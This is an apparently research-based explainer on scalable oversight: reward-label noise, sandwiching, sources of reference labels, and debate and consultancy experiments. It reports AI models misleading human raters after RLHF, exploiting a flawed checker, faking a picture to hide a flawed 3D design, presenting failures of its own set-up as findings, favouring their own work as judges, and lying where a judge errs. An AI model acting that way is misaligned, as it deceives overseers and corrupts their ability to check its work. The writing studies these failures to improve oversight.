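
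In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later re-examined the experiment and found serious faults in the set-up. On the story questions, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded correct, whether or not they were.

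The model in training also had little to go on. It received only the beginning of each story, cut to fit a limit of 482 tokens, while the stories average about 5,000. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened texts, it judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could usually only guess and make the guess sound good. In the programming task, the software cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

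Fluri and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two story set-ups. They used a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but hid and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result.

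According to the ICLR Blogposts re-examination, Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the information because people who evaluate long texts in practice don't see everything either. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier study could not read the whole story. The re-examination responds that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

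The criticism of the set-up is convincing, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer, with a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. But the re-examination retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Fluri and colleagues also accept the general risk, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already caused misleading behaviour in real products.

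The criticism weakens the measurements of human judgement less. Unlike the reward model, the evaluators had the story in front of them, and they still accepted 70% of the wrong answers on which Wen and colleagues compared the model before and after training. Whatever led the model to write those arguments, three minutes was too little time for people to find the flaws in them.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

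Random labelling errors do little damage to a reward model's accuracy. Shen and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model on four public datasets after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, 13 of the 16 reward models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy on new comparisons, and the worst kept 79%.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. Suppose raters prefer the better answer with probability $q$, and someone then swaps a share $f$ of the labels at random. The better answer now appears as the preferred one with probability

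$$q' = (1-f)\,q + f\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped, $q'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $q$, and the better answer still gets the higher score. But the gap between the scores shrinks. If $q$ is 88%, swapping 30% of the labels lowers it to 65%, and the gap falls from 2 to about 0.6. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it stays the same. Shen and colleagues saw the gap shrink in their reward models, whose predicted probabilities bunched around 50% as they swapped more labels.

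*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the same pattern on HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality checks would catch, but it noticeably narrowed the score gaps. When the labels were purely random, and so contained no information, the reward model's scores still followed the length of the answers.

Random labels reduce a reward model's accuracy on difficult questions first. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced some labels with random ones, about half of which would be right by luck. When the share of random labels rose from 25% to 50%, the reward model's accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 87.8% on safety questions, but from 72.2% to 61.9% on reasoning questions.

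The effect of wrong labels on the final model is also small at first and then grows quickly. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that adding 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points as long as fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong. Once more than 40% were wrong, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

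These results are reassuring only if errors are spread evenly, and real errors probably are not. In the example of 100 comparisons, raters give the wrong label about 18% of the time overall, below the 30% that most of the reward models withstood. But on the 20 hard comparisons, raters choose the wrong answer 69% of the time, so the reward model learns to prefer it. A reward model that chose the wrong answer on all 20 and the right one on the other 80 would also score better on the standard check, matching 90% of the raters' choices, while one that was always right would match only 82%.

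*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise, and argues that noise in preference data depends on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous ones. Some of that 39% probably reflects taste or near-equal answers rather than error. But if the errors cluster on complex prompts, experiments that swap labels at random will tend to understate their harm.

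A shared error also does more harm if the model in training can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on automatic checkers, the programs and AI judges that grade answers during training. Mistakes that a model can't turn into extra reward act much like random noise, but others change what the model does. In one case, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. A preference for long or confident answers is easy to exploit, because any model can write more and hedge less.

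The same review reports that training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. This suggests that even a judge that is right about 80% of the time can make a model worse, though the thresholds may be different for human raters and open-ended questions.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a possible remedy, which is to adjust the reward model's Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's choice is likely to reflect what the rater really values. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than standard ones did. The adjustment requires some idea of where raters go wrong. Xing's analysis of attention showed that this can't be learned from their choices alone, so it has to come from someone who can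 tell which answers are wrong.

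## How a hard comparison becomes a test of oversight

To test oversight with hard comparisons, researchers need judges who are likely to choose wrongly, a method that might help them, and reference labels that stay hidden until scoring. They then measure how much closer the method brings the judges' choices to the labels. The labels are the hardest part to get right, because they have to be reliable on exactly the comparisons that people get wrong.

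### Sandwiching

The best-known design comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), which suggested that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had learned enough about symptoms and remedies to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. In practice GPT-3 tended to imitate a random internet user. Training it on people's choices between answers would not obviously fix this, because people can't tell whether it is giving the best advice it could when it has learned more than they have.

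Cotra wanted researchers to practise on tasks of this kind, where no simple formula identifies a good answer. Go does not qualify, because its rules determine who won. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably made moves that top players could not recognise as good, but training could use the result of the game directly, without anyone judging the moves.

The proposal was to place a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and to find a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. Cotra called this *sandwiching*. In one example, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people fluent in both, then try to reach the same quality with people who speak only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary. The design is simpler for comparisons. Non-experts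 choose between two answers with whatever help the method being tested provides, experts judge the same pairs, and the researchers count how often the choices match.

The experts must only grade the result. In the discussion that followed the proposal, one commenter predicted that many readers would miss this condition, and Cotra agreed that it deserved more emphasis. If researchers train the model on expert labels, the experts have supervised it, and nobody will be able to do that for a model that surpasses everyone. The same problem arises if researchers keep adjusting a method until its results match the experts' verdicts.

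The commenter also doubted that the problem would be easy to solve. For centuries, business owners who don't know the law have hired lawyers who don't know the business to write their contracts, and an owner who happens to know contract law still tends to get a better one. The commenter saw an 80% chance that nobody would find a solution that works across different fields without major conceptual progress. Cotra thought it was too early to tell, because few people had tried.

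Another objection is that experts and non-experts may disagree because their values differ. If the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support a right to it, a method that moves one group's answers toward the other's has not corrected a mistake. Sandwiching therefore suits the question about the medical test much better than the one about disciplining a pet.

### Four requirements

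A follow-up post from the same year lists four things a sandwiching project needs: a trustworthy measure of success, a model more capable than its supervisors, room to improve on simple methods, and a plausible way to do so. The comparison about the medical test can illustrate all four.

Success is measurable because anyone scoring the experiment can confirm by arithmetic that the chance of illness is about 2%, however persuasive the other answer is.

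The supervisors are the hurried raters, who choose correctly 31% of the time. Current models can do the calculation easily, but on less familiar questions the experimenters would have to check that the model is more capable than the raters. They could do this by training a copy of it on the reference labels. If even that copy chose badly, the experimenters would learn nothing about oversight from a failure under the raters' supervision, because the model would lack the ability to choose well.

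Simple methods leave room for improvement if they do badly, and the supervision should be the reason they do. A larger reward model trained on these raters' choices would only learn their preference for the 95% answer more precisely. The post treats this as the ideal case. On many tasks, a more capable model does better even under poor supervision, which makes it harder to tell how much a method contributed.

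However, the obvious remedies also count as simple methods. If telling raters to write down the numbers for 1,000 people solves the problem within a minute, a more elaborate method has to outperform that instruction, not just raters with no help.

One plausible method is to have a model split the long answer into separate claims and restate each one with numbers of people instead of percentages. Without a statistician's help, the rater would then see the claim that 95% of those who test positive are ill next to a count of one sick person and fifty healthy ones. The post recommends simple methods aimed at the particular difficulty, even if they would eventually stop working on harder tasks.

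A single comparison can't test the method, though, because a judge who always picks the shorter answer would get this one right without understanding it. A usable test needs hundreds of comparisons that cover many kinds of error, and the long, confident answer should be correct in about half of them.

### Where reference labels come from

The most direct source is people who do the work for a living. OpenAI released a test of this kind, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers the products of ordinary jobs, such as legal briefs and engineering blueprints, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that people with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that take an expert four to seven hours, AI models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group of experts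 graded the results without knowing which were human. An oversight experiment could show two of the graded legal briefs to people with no legal training and check whether they pick the one the expert picked.

Labels like these require a lot of expert work. GDPval's smaller set has 220 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations. Producing one human answer to every task takes experts roughly 900 to 1,500 hours in total, not counting grading. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the company's researchers do not see it as a full replacement for experts.

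Experts can also have different ideas of what their job involves. Transformer points out that a camp director may spend the day managing activities and equipment, while someone with the same job title at a community centre mostly schedules rooms and does paperwork. Experience doesn't guarantee agreement with the reference standard either, as the most senior lawyers in JudgmentBench showed.

A judge no more skilled than the rater can still provide a good label if given more time, as Wen and colleagues' readers were, or more information. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a case where more information would be enough. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an appealing picture of the design, but its actual 3D model was flawed. A rater who saw only the picture might well prefer GPT-5.5's answer, while a judge who opened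 the 3D file could find the flaws.

The drawback is that this rater lacks only a file. This is an *information gap*, where the judge is weaker because something is hidden. In a *capability gap*, the judge sees everything but knows or understands less. A method can close an information gap, such as the one in tests that hide a passage from the judge, just by passing on the missing material. That would not help someone who has the flawed 3D model open but doesn't know what to look for.

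A program or a calculation can sometimes settle which answer is right. For part of the reward model test in *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) added constraints to users' requests, such as "Answer without the letter u", and had a program check which answers complied. In most of the test, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The table shows how the researchers established the correct answer in each of the six parts, and the highest score among the leading models they list.

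| Part | Prompts | How the researchers identified correct answers | Highest score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI models judged each answer separately and had to agree | 83% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the constraint | 55% |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote selected candidates, and people checked each one | 81% |
| Safety | 450 | An AI model applied a rubric | 97% |
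| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to an altered version of the prompt | 98% |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers checked the answers by hand | 88% |

Judges scored lowest on the part with the most certain labels, even though a simple program can check whether a text contains the letter u. A comparison can therefore be hard for a judge but easy to label. Training can usually use such a program instead of a judge, so these comparisons stand in for the oversight problem only if the experimenter doesn't let the judge use the program.

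The factuality labels are less certain. Requiring two AI models to agree removes many doubtful labels, but probably also many of the subtlest errors, and both models can make the same mistake.

A label is more informative if an expert also marks where the answer goes wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified the specific errors in its reasoning. For some of the datasets, the researchers prompted models to introduce a flaw and reviewed the results by hand. Experts improved or rewrote some of these results.

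Recchia and colleagues then asked leading models to find the flaws. Performance varied, so a model that did poorly on one dataset could judge a more capable model. On some tasks human experts beat even the best model, as sandwiching requires. But those results date from March 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Also, because the errors in the datasets make the final conclusion wrong, a judge who already knows the right conclusion can reject a solution without finding the error.

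The easiest reference label to get is the majority choice of several raters, but a panel can do very badly on hard comparisons, as the earlier example with 11 raters showed. Using its verdicts as reference labels would penalise any method that helped people see the panel's mistake. For the maths questions, Malik and colleagues used a majority vote among models' answers only to find candidates, then verified every one by hand.

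### What wrong reference labels do to the results

Suppose the reference labels are right with probability $r$, a judge is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The measured accuracy then follows the same formula as agreement between two raters of unequal accuracy:

$$m = ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

If 80% of the labels are right, a judge with a true accuracy of 95% scores 77%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 71%. A judge who is never wrong scores 80%. The judges are still ranked correctly, but the gap between the first two shrinks from 10 points to 6, and scores in the seventies vary more by chance than higher scores do. Detecting the difference with the same confidence therefore takes about six times as many comparisons.

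If the experimenters know how accurate the labels are, they can reverse the calculation:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m - \frac{1}{2}}{2r - 1}.$$

With $m = 0.71$ and $r = 0.8$, this gives back the true accuracy of 85%. The calculation fails if the judge and the people who made the labels tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a judge who made exactly the same mistakes would score 100% while being right 80% of the time, and would outscore a judge who is never wrong. A shared preference for long answers would also inflate the judge's score.

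Wrong labels do more damage when researchers search for hard comparisons. An obvious way to find such comparisons is to take a large dataset and keep the items where raters contradict the reference label. Suppose 10% of 1,000 labels are wrong and a rater is right 80% of the time, again with independent errors.

| | Comparisons | Rater contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 900 | 180 |
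| Label is wrong | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 |

The search finds 260 "hard" comparisons, but 80 of them, or 31%, are mislabelled. A perfect judge would score only 69% on this set. A method that improved people's judgement would raise their score on the 180 correctly labelled comparisons and lower it on the other 80.

Stricter selection makes this worse, because a label that several sensible people all reject may well be wrong. If the researchers keep only comparisons where three independent raters all contradict the label, they get about 7 with correct labels and 51 with wrong ones, so 88% of the set is mislabelled. Real raters share some of their errors, which lowers this percentage. If they are right 31% of the time on a fifth of the comparisons and 95% of the time on the rest, as in the earlier example, 54% of the selected set is mislabelled.

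An expert can filter out most of the wrong labels by judging the selected comparisons again without seeing the original labels. An expert who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would confirm 171 of the 180 correct labels in the first set and only 4 of the 80 wrong ones. Keeping only the confirmed items would leave 175 comparisons, about 2% of them mislabelled, and would require 260 expert judgements instead of 1,000.

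### What a score should reward

Even with perfect labels, the share of correct choices can overstate how well a method works. For example, a rater might correctly reject the 95% answer, but only because it is too long. If a judge finds the real flaw in a share $f$ of comparisons and guesses on the rest, the judge's accuracy is $f + (1-f)/2$. A judge who finds the flaw only half the time would therefore score 75%. Recchia and colleagues object that most oversight experiments have scored only the verdict. With experts' notes on each error, researchers can also check whether the judge found the flaw.

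Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how far an oversight mechanism favours truth-telling over deception by the AI model being judged. They call this measure the *agent score difference*. They argue that earlier experiments, particularly those on debate (where two AI models argue in front of a judge), do not generalise to other methods. They also provide software for testing different methods in the same way.

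A simplified version shows why this can lead to a different conclusion than accuracy does. Suppose the judge chooses whichever answer seems more likely to be right, and a model earns the probability that the judge assigns to its answer. With method A, the judge assigns the honest answer a probability of 60% in every comparison. With method B, the judge assigns it 95% in 90 of every 100 comparisons and only 10% in the other 10.

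| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Average reward for always being honest | 0.60 | 0.865 |
| Average reward for always being dishonest | 0.40 | 0.135 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Average reward for lying only where it pays | 0.60 | 0.945 |

Method A is more accurate, but method B gives a model a much stronger incentive to be honest on average. The average incentive often matters more for training, because the judge's verdicts become the reward. But an average can hide exceptions, as the last row shows. Under method B, a model that can recognise the 10 comparisons the judge gets wrong earns the most reward by lying in those and being honest in the rest. An experiment should therefore also report how the method does on the comparisons where dishonesty works best.

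A score can also discourage strong preferences between equally correct answers. One prompt in the Ties section of RewardBench 2 asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" gets 3.0, "green" gets 2.2 and the wrong answer "brown" gets 2.0, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 0.8 while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.2, so training on those scores would mostly teach a model to say "red".

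### Where experts are still better than models

Sandwiching with human experts works only while the experts are better than the model, and by late 2026 that is no longer true of many tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on its coding and optimisation tasks. On a newer set of harder tasks, the best public models succeed about half the time on work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In one of Cotra's original examples, the task was short programming puzzles, the experts were software engineers and the supervisors were people who can't code. Test suites can still provide labels for such puzzles, but the engineers may no longer be better judges than the model.

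People keep a clearer lead in open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its employees' tasks and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on those involving judgement. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

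One failure from that round would make a good basis for a hard comparison. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up might believe the finding, though an experienced researcher would suspect that the set-up had caused the failures.

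Newer models did not close the gap in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

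The Remote Labor Index shows a similar pattern for freelance work. It consists of real projects that freelancers completed on Upwork. Human raters inspect the AI's results, with the freelancer's own work available for reference, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. The Decoder reports that by mid-2026 the best AI agent completed 16% of the projects at a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. The index includes only projects that people can evaluate by looking at them, so it leaves out many kinds of expert work.

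*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could find a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The test covers only one technique, but it has a numerical result to compare against, which is unusual for open-ended research.

Experimenters therefore face a trade-off between certain labels and a clear expert advantage. Labels are most certain for tasks such as writing code with thorough tests, where experts are often no longer better. Experts are still clearly better at planning research or designing a graphic, but there the label depends partly on one organisation's standards, and another expert might disagree.

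AI models can't simply serve as the better-placed judges for this kind of work. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, and greater capability may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased toward their own work and were sometimes more so. The Decoder reports that AI judges also could not replace the human evaluators in the freelance study. If a model with this bias supplied the reference labels for comparisons between its own work and a person's, a rater who correctly chose the better human work would lose points.

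## Standard language datasets as substitutes, and where they fall short

Many oversight experiments use question-answering datasets, originally built to test language models, rather than chatbot answers. These datasets are free and come with answer keys, so researchers don't have to pay experts for reference labels. Researchers can also easily turn them into comparisons by showing a judge a question with its correct answer and one wrong answer, then asking which answer is better. However, the best-known successes come from experiments that hid a text from the judge, and the same methods have worked less reliably when the judge could see everything.

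Oversight researchers often use two standard datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many require specialised knowledge. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Researchers usually select the QuALITY questions that most people got wrong with 45 seconds to search the text but everyone got right with unlimited time, which makes them suitable as hard comparisons.

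### People with an unreliable assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of sandwiching on both datasets, using the answer keys in place of experts. Five people per dataset answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot, which they could question however they liked, then 100 without it. For QuALITY, they had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the chatbot had the full text.

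| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates from earlier work) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. The chatbot's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is rough because it relies on a guess that a committee of experts would score 90%.

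The participants worked out their own methods. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking which option was right, so that an early wrong answer would not sway them. On MMLU, they asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation between options, which exposed contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

They also became too confident. On MMLU, the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, and 16 of those answers were wrong. Only the answer key revealed these errors, so in a real oversight problem, which has no key, nobody could have said which of the 84 answers to doubt.

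The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy barely improved from the first half of the work to the second. A bigger problem is that whether a dataset is hard enough for sandwiching can depend on a single participant. Bowman and colleagues left one person out of the results for each dataset. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the chatbot, so they did not fit the role of a non-expert. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%.

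### Debates about a hidden story

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a judge to supervise more capable AI systems. Two systems defend opposite answers, and each has a reason to point out the other's false claims. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

In early tests on QuALITY, debate did not help judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer and to pick up to three passages from the story as evidence. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story. Seeing the selected passages made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

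The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, which could explain the failure. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and selected passages, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

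In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read it, reply to each other and show the judge short excerpts that the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert assigned to defend one answer, which was wrong half the time. Consultancy is meant as a worst case of RLHF, where one model tries to sound right and the judge has no other source.

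With human experts arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate lost its advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 rarely produced new evidence, and it was less persuasive than human consultants when defending the wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time when GPT-4 did this, compared with 60% when human consultants did.

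Michael and colleagues also scored judges on their confidence. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability $p$ and has asked for $t$ further rounds receives

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who stops at the start with 50% on each answer scores −1. Stopping then with 95% on the correct answer scores −0.07, but 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.32, so a few confident mistakes outweigh many successes. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, judges were right at least 74% of the time but would have scored better on average by stopping at the start with 50%.

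A few months later, debates between models worked too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 drafts of each argument. A second model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive draft. Judges never saw the story, but a program checked whether each quotation matched the text.

| | Model judges | Human judges |
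|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge with access to the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the whole story. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because extra persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. The debate result matters for training because developers could reward a debater for winning without knowing which answer is right.

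Researchers at Anthropic tried such training on a small scale (Radhakrishnan, 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). They rewarded a model for arguments that persuaded a judge model, and also trained the judge on the correct answers. Each side wrote only an opening statement. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, who saw the question and the two answers but no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the arguments added about 6 percentage points before training and 11 after it.

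In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a similar benefit from training debaters on long-text questions, but not from training consultants to persuade a judge.

### A missing text is easier to supply than a missing skill

In all of the successful debates above, the only gap between judge and debaters was an information gap, because the judge did not have the story. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both list this as a limitation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that the gap should ideally come from differences in several abilities, because future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge.

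A debater can quote from a text that the judge doesn't have. But a judge who lacks a skill needs an explanation, and has to decide whether it is sound while the other debater offers a different one.

Much of the judges' accuracy in the story debates seems to have come from verified quotations. Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues had also found that selected passages helped their judges but arguments did not.

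Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on such evidence. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story that the judge couldn't check. They suggest that simulators might play a similar role in mathematics, and experimental data in physics. But a judge may need to know some physics to understand what an experiment shows, while anyone can check a quotation against a text.

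Kenton and colleagues found another sign that debate helped mainly by passing on information. When an article was hidden from their model judges, all but the weakest did better with a debate than with no help. All of them did better still when given the article. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude from the earlier studies in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of debate's gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better.

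The choice of dataset also favoured debate. Khan and colleagues first tried debates without hidden text on ten other tasks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. The judge did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on every task except TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Switching to a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not help on MMLU either. One difficulty was that models assigned a wrong answer on MMLU often gave up or pointed out the error themselves. A long story contains quotations that can support either side, so a debate could at least begin. That is a sensible reason to choose QuALITY, but success there is weak evidence about other kinds of question.

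A reader who liked the paper made much the same objection in an online discussion of it. The experiment assumes that the judge and the AI are equally clever and differ only in what they know, and the reader wanted the abstract to say so. A more natural test would use physics questions and a weaker model as judge, to see whether debate beats simply asking the judge.

The researchers agreed that the abstract needed a qualification, and it now names QuALITY. They replied that they had spent only a few weeks on the other tasks and had not trained any models, so those failures were weak evidence against debate. Models weaker than GPT-4 had been poor judges, and no model was yet far enough ahead of GPT-4 for GPT-4 to judge its debates. They said it would count against debate if newer models could answer many questions that GPT-4 could not, but their debates did not help GPT-4 answer them.

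### Debates with nothing hidden

Later experiments come close to that test, with mixed results. Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks. On the tasks with only a question and two answers, including MMLU, the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the outcome depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with a debate, though in that case the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

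Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the researchers describe consultancy as probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Real models usually try to give an answer they would choose themselves. When the researchers let consultants pick a side, judges were just as convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. Debate was better at exposing wrong choices, but judges were somewhat less accurate when the choice was right.

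Elasky and colleagues dropped assigned positions altogether. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with using the first model alone. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores low. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions.

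In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings, but it suggests measuring two things before relying on a critic: whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

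People have also judged debates with nothing hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements. The study had 507 participants across all its conditions, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic.

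Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance, and random guessing would have raised it to 50%. After debate, people were about 8 points above chance, compared with 34 to 38 points for human judges in the debates about hidden stories. The participants, questions and debaters all differed, so the hidden text can't explain the whole gap, but someone who had read only the 2024 result would have expected debate to help much more on unfamiliar science.

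Models benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so statements obscure enough to test the public may be too easy to test a model.

Hidden-text experiments are still useful. Radhakrishnan wrote in 2023 that capability gaps were probably closer to the situation people will eventually face, but that hidden-text tasks plausibly have similar dynamics and were easier to get working with the models of the time. In both settings, the expert decides what the judge sees. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Someone supervising an AI agent that has produced thousands of files would face the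 same difficulty, even with permission to open every file.

The story debates are encouraging for that situation, because judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing on average only 3.5% of the text. The debates are much weaker evidence about a judge who can read every file and still not understand what is wrong.

### What short answers leave out

Comparisons made from dataset questions lack much of what makes real comparisons hard. In a multiple-choice dataset, the two answers about the medical test would be "2%" and "95%". The rater would still need to do the arithmetic, but would not have to weigh good advice against a serious error or avoid being swayed by four confident paragraphs.

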